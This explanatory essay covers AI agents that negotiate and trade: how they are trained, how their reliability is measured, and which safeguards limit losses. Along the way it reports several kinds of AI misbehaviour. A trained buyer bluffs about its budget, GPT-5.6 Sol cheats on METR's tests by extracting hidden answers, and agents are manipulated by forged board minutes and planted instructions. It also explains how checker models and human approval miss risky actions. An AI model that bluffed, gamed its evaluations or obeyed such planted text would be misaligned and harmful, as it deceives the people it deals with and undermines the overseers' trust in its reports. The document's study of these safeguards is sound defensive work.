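The model first learned to open with very low offers, which sellers refused, and the negotiations deadlocked. It then raised its offers, and lowered them again once it had become better at keeping the seller talking. Some of this persuasion was bluffing, and the reward included no incentive for honesty. In the cologne negotiation, the model claimed that it could go no higher than $30 when its budget allowed $26 more.

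Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 new products, with sellers who had instructions to beg, insult or refuse nearly everything:

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Buyer before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 0.402 | 0.013 |
| Begging | 0.695 | 0.380 | −0.017 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 0.126 | −0.158 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.001 | −0.369 |

The trained buyer also beat GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against, by 0.408 to 0.182. This is good evidence that the right reward can greatly improve bargaining without a larger model.

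The result for begging sellers is weaker evidence about kindness than it looks. Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's low score to "artificial empathy", but begging lowered that score only from 0.402 to 0.380, which is within the margin of error. Insults lowered it far more. They also say the trained buyer more than doubled the share of the surplus that the strongest competitors got from begging sellers, but their own figures, 0.699 against 0.419, show an increase of about two-thirds. A buyer that closes 77 per cent of its deals at an average of 0.699 can't have an average reward above about 0.54, so the reported 0.695 is probably too high or one of the other figures is wrong. The trained buyer would still be ahead at 0.54.

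GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never offered more than its budget in these tests. It scored low because it missed savings, so its scores don't explain why a seller would accept a price below its limit. The training reduced how often the smaller model went over budget with the neutral seller, from about 10 per cent of negotiations to 0.1 per cent.

The study gives no direct evidence about unfamiliar tactics. Begging, insults and stubbornness are all standard in negotiation, and no seller cited an invented treaty or sent a forged document. The training might still help, because the penalty for going over budget applied whatever the seller said. A buyer that learned this as a firm rule could ignore the Geneva Coffee Convention without having heard of it. But the rule would not help it judge whether a message raising its budget was genuine, and a buyer trained only on price might also ignore true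 claims that should matter, such as a fault in the goods. Testing the model against the whimsical strategies before and after training would help answer some of these questions.

Training against one kind of seller has a more general limit. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single bargaining policy does best against every opponent. Any fixed policy sends some messages very rarely, so it does badly against an opponent that makes a large concession only in response to one of those messages. The proof concerns the best possible profit, though. A seller with a known reservation price can avoid a loss against every opponent by refusing any offer below that price.

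### Whether larger or newer models solve the problem

Larger models usually lose money less often. The small model in the coffee market did far worse than the two large ones, and each company's most expensive model bought the fewest fake presents. Letting a model reason before it answers also seems to help. In the tests of the 30-billion-parameter buyer, five models negotiated both with and without reasoning, and all five went over budget less often with it:

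| Model | Over budget without reasoning | Over budget with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.56% | 0.00% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.39% | 0.20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.77% | 0.78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.39% | 6.25% |

Size alone is a poor predictor of performance across model families. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, went over budget in 15.6 per cent of negotiations, compared with 6.5 per cent for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion. The Qwen model with 235 billion parameters earned a reward of 0.112, less than half that of gpt-oss-120b, which is about half its size.

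Newer models have not removed the problem either. Determined testers could still exploit the later versions of Claude in Anthropic's shop. Sonnet 5 tried to accept losses in a simple bargaining game, and all six models tested on the scam websites were recent. Most of those six were the cheaper models in their companies' ranges, so the flagships might do better. It is unknown whether they would do well enough, because the warning sentence shows that a model can have the ability to spot a scam and not use it.

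*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that a firm should choose a model's capability, provider and configuration separately, instead of assuming that a more capable agent bargains better. The evidence mostly supports this. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed the results on scam websites as much as switching between the best and worst of the six models, and sixty rounds of training took a mid-sized model past GPT-5.4. An upgrade can also change how an agent bargains without visible signs, so a firm needs to repeat its tests after replacing a model, even if the new one is better at everything else.

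## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

Repeating tests after an upgrade helps a firm only if the tests measure the right things. Most tests of agents report average success, the share of tasks an agent completes. Two agents with the same average can still be very different to work with.

### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

Suppose the warehouse tries two purchasing agents on 100 orders, and each gets 90 right. Agent A gets every order in euros right and every order in a foreign currency wrong. Agent B has a one-in-ten chance of getting each order wrong. The manager can give the foreign orders to a clerk and leave the rest to A. B's mistakes could be anywhere, so somebody has to check all 100 orders.

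A single run of the test can't tell the manager which kind of agent the warehouse has, but running the same orders several times can. Researchers call the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in *k* attempts pass@k, and the share that it completes every time pass^k. With five attempts at each order, the two agents would get:

| Agent | Average success | At least once in five | All five times |
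|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

B looks better to a user who can make five attempts and keep the best, as a programmer often can. An agent making a purchase spends money on its first attempt, so pass^k is usually more relevant. If B reordered the same pallets every week, it would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of getting through a year without a mistake.

### Twelve measures of reliability

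Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure such differences. The Princeton group looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries judge their systems, and derived four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
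| Robustness | How much success falls when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users word a request differently |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident about tasks it gets right (discrimination), and a combination of the two (the Brier score) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

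The order of actions can matter even when the result is right. An agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock may be interrupted between the two steps, leaving the customer charged for an item that may be out of stock.

To measure whether runs end the same way, the researchers ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of those runs that succeeded, the task's score is:

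(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. In the long run, A would score 1 and B would score 0.64.

This formula replaced a faulty one. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the group's latest results, the preprint's formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all end the same way. Four successes in five therefore scored as badly as a coin flip, until four readers pointed out the mistake. The new formula is much better but scores slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0, because five coin flips sometimes all land the same way. B would average about 0.71.

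For robustness, the researchers compared success under changed and normal conditions. The score for wording is:

min(success with reworded requests / success with original requests, 1)

If an agent's score falls from 80 to 72 per cent when users type casually, its ratio is 0.9 (72 divided by 80). GPT-4o reworded the requests with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In separate runs, the researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail, or renamed data fields and changed date formats.

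For predictability, each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. If *c* is that confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the Brier score is:

1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Suppose that A is 95 per cent confident about the orders it gets right and 30 per cent confident about the others. It scores 0.99. B is 90 per cent confident about every order and scores 0.91. B's confidence is perfectly calibrated, since B gets 90 per cent of orders right, but the manager can't use that confidence to choose which orders to check.

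### Scoring harm

The researchers had GPT-4o read the record of each run and look for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount, skipping an identity check or accepting a false claim of authority. GPT-4o also rated how serious the problems were. The researchers converted its ratings to weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and counted only the worst breach in each task. The compliance score is the share of tasks without a breach, and the harm score is 1 minus the average weight in the tasks that had one. Together they give a measure of risk:

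risk = (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

With a weight of 0.25 for minor breaches and 1 for severe ones, an agent with eight minor breaches in 100 tasks has a risk of 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. An agent with two severe breaches in 100 tasks has the same risk (0.02 × 1). But if each minor breach overcharges a customer by €5 and each severe one sends €12,000 to a swindler, the first agent's breaches cost €40 and the second's cost €24,000. A firm that knows what its mistakes cost should use those amounts instead of the weights.

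Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster. This is sensible, but the harm score is also an average, so it could hide a rare disaster too.

### Reliability improved less than accuracy

The final version of the study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested them on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also tested the models on τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds for an airline's simulated customers. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

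Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. In late November 2026, the agents' accuracy on the tracker ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while their overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87.

These ranges exaggerate the difference somewhat, because even a very poor agent gets a fairly high reliability score. The least accurate agent on the tracker had the fifth-highest score for ending repeated runs the same way, mostly because it kept failing the same tasks. A fairer comparison is how much of the distance from the least accurate agent's score to a perfect score the most accurate agent covers. It covers about 76 per cent of that distance for accuracy and 52 per cent for reliability.

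Some of the improvement in reliability may also just be improvement in accuracy. The tracker's overall predictability score matches the Brier score for every agent, and the Brier score goes up when an agent succeeds more often. An agent that always states its true success rate would score 0.75 if it succeeded half the time and 0.84 if it succeeded 80 per cent of the time, even though it would be no better at spotting its own mistakes in the second case.

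Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but many still can't tell which tasks they got wrong. On discrimination, which measures this ability, the most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. On τ-bench, most models' confidence didn't help identify their failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A firm that lets an agent decide when to ask a person for help would be relying on the agent to recognize when it is likely to be wrong.

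Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but some did much worse when users reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The most common breach on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Objections to the method

Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability ensures reliability only if a model never fails. Two models that sometimes fail can have the same accuracy but fail in very different ways, as A and B do.

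Consistency isn't always desirable. The researchers give the example of a brainstorming tool, which should produce different ideas each time, and they let users leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose. A negotiator should refuse every price below its reservation price, but if it always makes the same concessions in the same order, a regular counterpart will learn to wait for them.

The results may also depend on how the researchers ran the agents. They used one set of supporting software for each benchmark. They also set temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero wherever they could. Agents in ordinary use often run at a higher temperature and may be less consistent.

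The benchmarks also had faults. Agents could find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to, or on public websites, until the team blocked access to both. A missing software component had also made agents fail every task with an Excel file. This would have lowered an agent's accuracy while making it look perfectly consistent on those tasks.

The harm scores are hard to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues describe them as generally high, meaning that most breaches were not severe. But ten of the 15 agents on the tracker score 0.50 or less, which means their average breach had at least medium weight. The safest agents commit so few breaches that one or two severe ones could change their scores substantially.

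For agents that trade, the biggest limitation of these robustness tests is that the changes imitate ordinary variation and accidental faults. Nobody searched for a message that would make the agent fail. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can handle a customer's typing errors, but not that it can withstand deliberate deception, such as forged board minutes.

### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

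METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 per cent horizon. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the time a person needs.

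The two horizons are far apart. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, relays METR's figures from August 2025:

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |

GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon, the length of task it completed four times in five, was less than a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, the length it completed half the time. Its 50 per cent horizon was about 50 per cent longer than o3's, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 25 per cent longer.

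A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's two figures, gives these odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

(137 / *t*)^0.815

On 25-minute tasks, GPT-5's odds of success are four to one, an 80 per cent chance. If the curve kept the same shape, the model would succeed 90 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes and 99 per cent on tasks of about 30 seconds. The 30-second figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it lies far outside the range of the two measurements, but it shows how quickly a long horizon can shrink when a user needs high reliability.

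Newer models are harder to measure. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. OpenAI reviewed and approved the June report before METR published it.

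METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and presumably refer to 50 per cent success. If the ratio between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons were the same as for GPT-5, a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent would mean about seven hours at 80 per cent, but this is only a guess, since the ratio may well have changed.

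Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's trend overstates progress in real work. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress, but his point fits the Princeton finding that ability and reliability improve at different rates.

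These horizons don't carry over directly to trading. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks were all software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. A person could play the coffee game in a few minutes, so its length can't explain why some sellers lost money. An 80 per cent horizon also doesn't show whether a model fails a fifth of the tasks every time, like A, or fails every task a fifth of the time, like B.

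### The arithmetic of rare losses

An agent with access to a bank account needs to succeed far more than 80 per cent of the time, and small tests can't show whether it does. The 26 airline tasks, run five times each, make 130 runs. GPT-5's loss rate against whimsical buyers in the coffee market was 0.5 per cent. An agent with the same chance of losing money on each run would complete all 130 without a loss about half the time.

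If each deal has the same chance *p* of a loss and the deals are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *n* deals is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 200 deals at 0.5 per cent, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Other cases work out as follows:

| Loss rate per deal | 200 deals | 1,000 deals | 10,000 deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 18% | 63% | Almost certain |
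| 0.01% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

Real losses may not be independent, because a buyer who finds a trick that works will probably use it again. Suppose losses come in runs of ten but the average rate is still 0.5 per cent. The chance of any loss in 200 deals then falls to about 10 per cent, but an unlucky shop loses money on ten deals. Most shops would see no losses and conclude their agent was safe.

The same formula shows how much a test with no losses proves. If the true loss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a loss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the rate were any higher, a test with no losses would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that an agent loses money in fewer than one deal in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000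 trials without a loss.

An agent has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing such a test. If its true loss rate were one in 20,000, half of what the tester allows, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a loss. After one loss, the tester would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

Large tests can be inexpensive. Manić paid about $70 for the 6,156 trips in his Christmas shopping test, and at that rate 30,000 trips would cost about $340. Longer negotiations with more expensive models would cost more, but would probably still be affordable for a firm that gives an agent its bank details.

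In Huang and colleagues' baseline, GPT-5 played 1,000 coffee games against an ordinary buyer without a loss, which puts its loss rate there below about 0.3 per cent. This is reassuring for small sales, but at 0.3 per cent a seller would still have a 45 per cent chance of at least one loss in 200 deals. The baseline can't show that GPT-5 was safer with ordinary buyers than Gemini 2.5 Flash was with whimsical ones. Gemini's loss rate was 0.2 per cent, and an agent with that rate would get through 1,000 games without a loss about one time in seven.

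### What a clean record covers

All of this assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the situations the agent will meet. The Yale experiment shows what can happen when they aren't. GPT-4.1 had no losses in 800 negotiations with four of the buyers, which would have put its loss rate below about 0.4 per cent. That estimate applied only to those four buyers, and against o3 the rate was 11.5 per cent.

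Rabanser and colleagues explain that reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under conditions stated in advance. This requires engineers to define failure, describe the demands on the system, and limit where people may use it. The researchers argue that nobody has settled any of these for AI agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it can encounter any web page or message, and the software around it keeps changing. The researchers therefore offer their metrics as a practical first step and don't claim to measure the probability of failure in that stricter sense.

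A small share of untested situations can matter more than all the tested ones. If *s* is the share of deals that are unlike the test, *p* the loss rate in familiar deals and *f* the rate in unfamiliar ones, the overall loss rate is:

(1 − *s*)*p* + *sf*

Suppose a firm has shown that *p*, the agent's loss rate on familiar deals, is no more than one in 10,000. If 1 per cent of its deals are unfamiliar and the loss rate on those, *f*, is one in ten, the overall rate is about 0.11 per cent, eleven times the limit shown in testing. A hostile buyer can make every deal unfamiliar, which raises the overall rate to *f*.

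A firm can roughly estimate *s* from its own records. If 30 of its last 1,000 deals were each the only one of their kind, then about 3 per cent of future deals will probably be of a kind it hasn't seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. The result depends on what counts as a kind of deal, and the method fails when somebody is inventing new kinds on purpose.

Testers can also generate unfamiliar cases instead of waiting for them. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that can automatically rename fields, reorder data and introduce faults, so that agents don't face the same test every time. For bargaining, Microsoft's method of turning Wikipedia articles into strategies already produces cases few people would think of.

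Suppose a seller faced all 30,000 of those strategies once without a loss. The simple rule would put its loss rate below one in 10,000, but that assumes the strategies are independent. Each article produced about twelve strategies, which may resemble one another. If the twelve from each article always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 2,500 independent cases, and the upper limit on the loss rate would be about 0.12 per cent. That limit would apply only to strategies from the same generator.

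A firm can check how far a result extends by keeping a second source of cases separate, such as attacks written by people or situations from its own records. If the agent loses money much more often on these, the generated cases have missed something important. For example, a generator that writes only what buyers say would never have produced the forged PDF that emptied the newsroom's vending machine. If the agent does equally well on both sources, the firm has better grounds for confidence, though a third source might still expose a new weakness.

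## Safeguards for a deployed agent

An agent that passes its tests may still fall for a trick that nobody tried, so a firm also needs safeguards that limit the damage. Many developers start by adding rules to the agent's prompt, such as "reject suspicious requests", but Huang and colleagues point out that such rules cover only the manipulation their writer can imagine. A rule can still help, and one sentence of warning prevented nearly all the losses on the scam websites that Wu and colleagues built. But the model reads the rule alongside the buyer's messages, which may persuade it to break the rule. A limit enforced by ordinary software still applies when that happens.

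### A price floor and what gets past it

In the coffee market, a developer could put a small program between the selling agent and the shop's order system. When the agent tries to accept an offer, the program calculates the price per bean and rejects the deal if it is below $4. The agent gets an error message and can make a counter-offer or walk away. The buyer's story has no effect because the program reads only the numbers. This check would have stopped every loss-making sale in Huang and colleagues' game, including those by Qwen3-4B.

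It would not have made the agent a good seller. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so these deals are all possible:

| Deal | Does a simple $4 floor allow it? | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 beans at $7.50 | Yes | +$14.00 |
| 5 beans at $6.00 | Yes | +$10.00 |
| 7 beans at $4.01 | Yes | +$0.07 |
| 10 beans at $3.00 | No | $0 |
| 6 beans at $4.50, then a $1 discount on each | Yes | −$3.00 |
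| 10 beans at "4" each, in worthless credits | Yes | −$40.00 |

If seven beans sell for $4.01 each, the buyer gets $27.93 of the $28 that the two parties gain together. A buyer who can't get the beans for $3 with a speech about rising seas may still get them for $4.01, and the shop will count that as a profitable sale. A floor of $5 would guarantee the seller a profit of at least a dollar a bean, but it would turn away an honest customer who could pay only $4.80. Getting more of the gain takes bargaining skill, which a floor can't supply but which Liu and colleagues improved by training on the value of the deal.

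The last two rows are faults in the program. It should check what the shop finally keeps, in dollars:

(payment − discounts − refunds − fees) / beans sent ≥ 4

The agent must not be able to change the $4 minimum price, and somebody has to update it when costs change, or the shop will repeat the workshop's mistake with its pallets. Budget limits for buying agents work similarly but also need a running total, since an agent with a limit of $500 per purchase can waste $5,000 in ten purchases. These checks are easy to build, and their main drawback is that they occasionally block a good deal, such as selling beans at $2 before they go stale, which then needs the owner's permission.

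Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, took the whole pricing decision away from the model. Their software acts for a freight broker, who wants to pay a haulage company as little as possible. In round *t* of ten, the broker's offer is:

minimum + (*t*/10)^(1/β) × (target − minimum)

Here β is 3 divided by the percentage by which the target exceeds the minimum. If the target is 1 per cent higher, β is 3, and by round five the broker has moved about 79 per cent of the way to its target. If the target is 7.5 per cent higher, β is 0.4, and the broker has moved only about 18 per cent of the way. The broker therefore concedes faster when it has less to save. A language model can put the offers into words, but the formula does not use the wording of the haulier's messages, so neither pleading nor a planted instruction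 can change it. Some software presumably still has to extract the haulier's price from its message, and could misread it.

In simulations against scripted hauliers, the formula reached a deal 64.4 per cent of the time and a 20-billion-parameter model that set its own prices did so 69.6 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In the deals they closed, the formula saved 69.0 per cent of the range between the broker's maximum and minimum price, and the model saved 64.2 per cent. If failed negotiations count as zero, both saved about 44 or 45 per cent. The formula closed 4.4 per cent of deals with the most stubborn hauliers and the model closed 32.9 per cent, so a broker who has to move a load today might prefer the model. Nguyen and colleagues used invented loads and did not test attacks, and two of the three researchers work for a freight company.

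### Accepted currencies and confirmed payment

The worthless credits got past the simple floor because the program compared two numbers without checking their units. To fix this, the program can reject any currency that isn't on an accepted list and convert the rest to dollars at rates the agent can't edit. If a yen is worth $0.007, an offer of 400 yen per bean is worth $2.80, which is below the floor, so the program blocks it. If the program took the rate from the agent instead, a buyer could get the beans at that price by persuading the agent that a yen is worth a cent.

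With the list, nobody has to estimate the chance that a strange currency is real, but the shop also refuses some real currencies. It can refuse fewer of them by adding its own store credits to the list and looking up each customer's balance in its own records, which would let it honour credits like the ones Claudius issued.

A buyer can still promise real dollars and never send them, so the shop should release goods only after a ledger shows the payment. A program should check this instead of the agent, because agents often neglect records they could consult. The program creates a payment request with a unique reference and waits until the bank reports the full amount under that reference. The reference prevents a customer from using one payment to collect two orders.

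This check can't stop an agent that sets its prices to zero, as one did in the newsroom. A buyer may also dispute a card payment after the goods have left. Honest buyers have to pay before receiving anything, so large deals may need escrow, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of this safeguard on its own, and Anthropic introduced payment links in its office shop at the same time as many other changes.

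### What a signed payment proves

A ledger can show that a buyer's money arrived, but not whether the buyer's principal authorised the purchase. New standards for agent payments try to record that authorisation. Google introduced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol or AP2, in 2025, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out its rules. Suppose a user wants a candle for no more than $30 and doesn't want to wait while the agent shops:

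1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", one describing what it may buy and the other what it may pay. A screen that runs no language model shows them to the user, and the user's approval produces a digital signature. The mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
2. The agent chooses a candle, and the shop signs the final basket.
3. The agent signs two "closed mandates" for that basket and price. Each contains a hash of the basket, a short code computed from its contents that would no longer match if anybody changed them.
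4. The shop checks the signatures, the hash and the user's limits on what to buy. The company that supplies the payment details checks the payment limits.
5. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts.

Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user who is present for the purchase approves the final basket directly. Whether or not the user is present, the checks have to run in ordinary code, so AP2 in effect gives the user a budget limit that nothing the agent says can override.

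AP2 is weak against mistakes made before the agent signs. The $6 fake candle from the Christmas test would satisfy a mandate for a candle under $30. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so a valid mandate can record a misunderstanding. It also doesn't check how well the agent bargained, so a seller that agreed to a bad price of $2 a bean would still get a valid record of the sale.

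Researchers have shown that this gap is easy to exploit. Debi and Zhu (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) built a shopping agent on AP2 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and planted instructions in the material it read. The instructions changed how the agent ranked products every time, without breaking any signature. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (*Beyond the Mandate*, 2026) examined the newer version of AP2, listed 48 threats, and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of system. They demonstrated all eight on software they had built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment to test. There is no evidence yet of how often such attacks happen in practice.

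*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in AP2's sample code and specification, and argues that the specification doesn't enforce limits on who may receive the money. But AP2 requires verifiers to check every constraint in an open mandate, so the disagreement may be about limits that a mandate doesn't have to include.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* also records what a user authorised. Mastercard presents it as a way to keep consumers and merchants in control. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes it more modestly as proof after the fact that helps settle disputes but doesn't prevent them. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure logins, announced it would develop agent-payment standards from both systems.

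### Who may propose and who may commit

A firm can also separate drafting from approval for decisions other than payments. The agent gets a tool for proposing a refund or a new price, but no tool for carrying out either. A separate component checks the proposal and carries it out if it passes. Code can do the check when the rule is numerical. Deciding whether a customer deserves a refund takes judgement, so firms may want a second model to do it.

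Seymour Cash failed at supervising the agent that ran the newsroom's vending machine, partly because the forged board minutes reached it through that agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that avoids part of this problem. Claude Code is a programming agent that runs commands on a user's computer, and a second model can block risky commands. The second model sees the user's requests and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so the agent can't argue with it and planted documents don't reach it.

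In the newsroom, a checker like this would have received the owner's instruction to make a profit and the proposal to cut every price to zero, but not the forged PDF. It couldn't have recognised genuine board minutes either, so the owner would have had to tell it about any real change of policy.

Anthropic reports that the second model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Agents on the scam websites made a similar mistake when they treated a request to book a flat as permission for a strange deposit.

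Using a second model to check the first also adds little protection if both work from the same incomplete instructions. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) reports five cases in which a negotiating model followed the rules in its prompt but missed at least one rule that the prompt left out. A model that judged the results from the same prompt approved four of the five.

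### When to ask a person

Some proposals should go to a human. The simplest trigger is value, such as a deal above $500. Other triggers are a new payee, a change to the whole price list, or a message claiming that somebody has raised the agent's limits. Code can detect all but the last even when the agent suspects nothing, which matters because shopping agents that called a bargain suspicious almost never asked the user about it. A buyer can get around a $500 threshold by splitting a $5,000 order into eleven smaller ones, so the software also needs to keep a running total for each customer. Even that fails if the buyer uses several names.

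*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how large companies already vary the level of approval they require for an agent's actions. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer.

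There are good reasons for an agent to ask for permission sparingly. In the largest test of human approval, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do programming tasks with Claude Code and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

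Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people with something to lose may do better. Real users approve 97 per cent of such requests, but most are probably harmless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but the difference also suggests that they pay more attention to a few large questions than to many small ones.

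People who try to check carefully also miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who supervised a programming agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in tasks where people found many defects as in tasks where people found few. Someone who approves a workbook after reading its totals, without changing an input to test them, could make the same mistake.

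Better displays may not be enough to help people catch an agent's errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve people used a web-browsing agent on tasks that included working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve attempts at that task ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With groups this small, a modest improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

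Reviewing more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each case after that, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. Sending this reviewer every action let through 57 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 42 per cent when only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions were sent. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one harmful request among dozens of harmless ones. Turan makes clear that the result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, so it doesn't show how many cases a firm's own staff can handle.

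Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative. A reviewer could easily approve "run price_update" by habit, but would be much less likely to overlook the problem if the request were "Set all 40 prices to $0 until further notice".

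*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes several safeguards for human review. A firm can measure its reviewers' attention by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. It can also rotate people between tasks and keep anyone who benefits from a decision from approving it, so a salesperson on commission shouldn't approve the agent's discounts.

Agents with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. For a shop that handles 200 deals a day and spends two minutes on each review, the difference would be nearly 40 minutes a day.

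Human approval is probably most useful for decisions that are rare, large and not urgent. Whether to accept the newsroom's board minutes was such a decision, and one call to Andon Labs would have shown that they were fake.

### Undoing a deal, and who pays if it stands

If nobody catches a mistake before the agent acts, the firm may still be able to reverse it. The firm can hold orders for a day before shipping, make price changes expire overnight, and use payment methods that allow refunds. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US government standards body, calls such mechanisms especially critical when no person checks the agent's work first.

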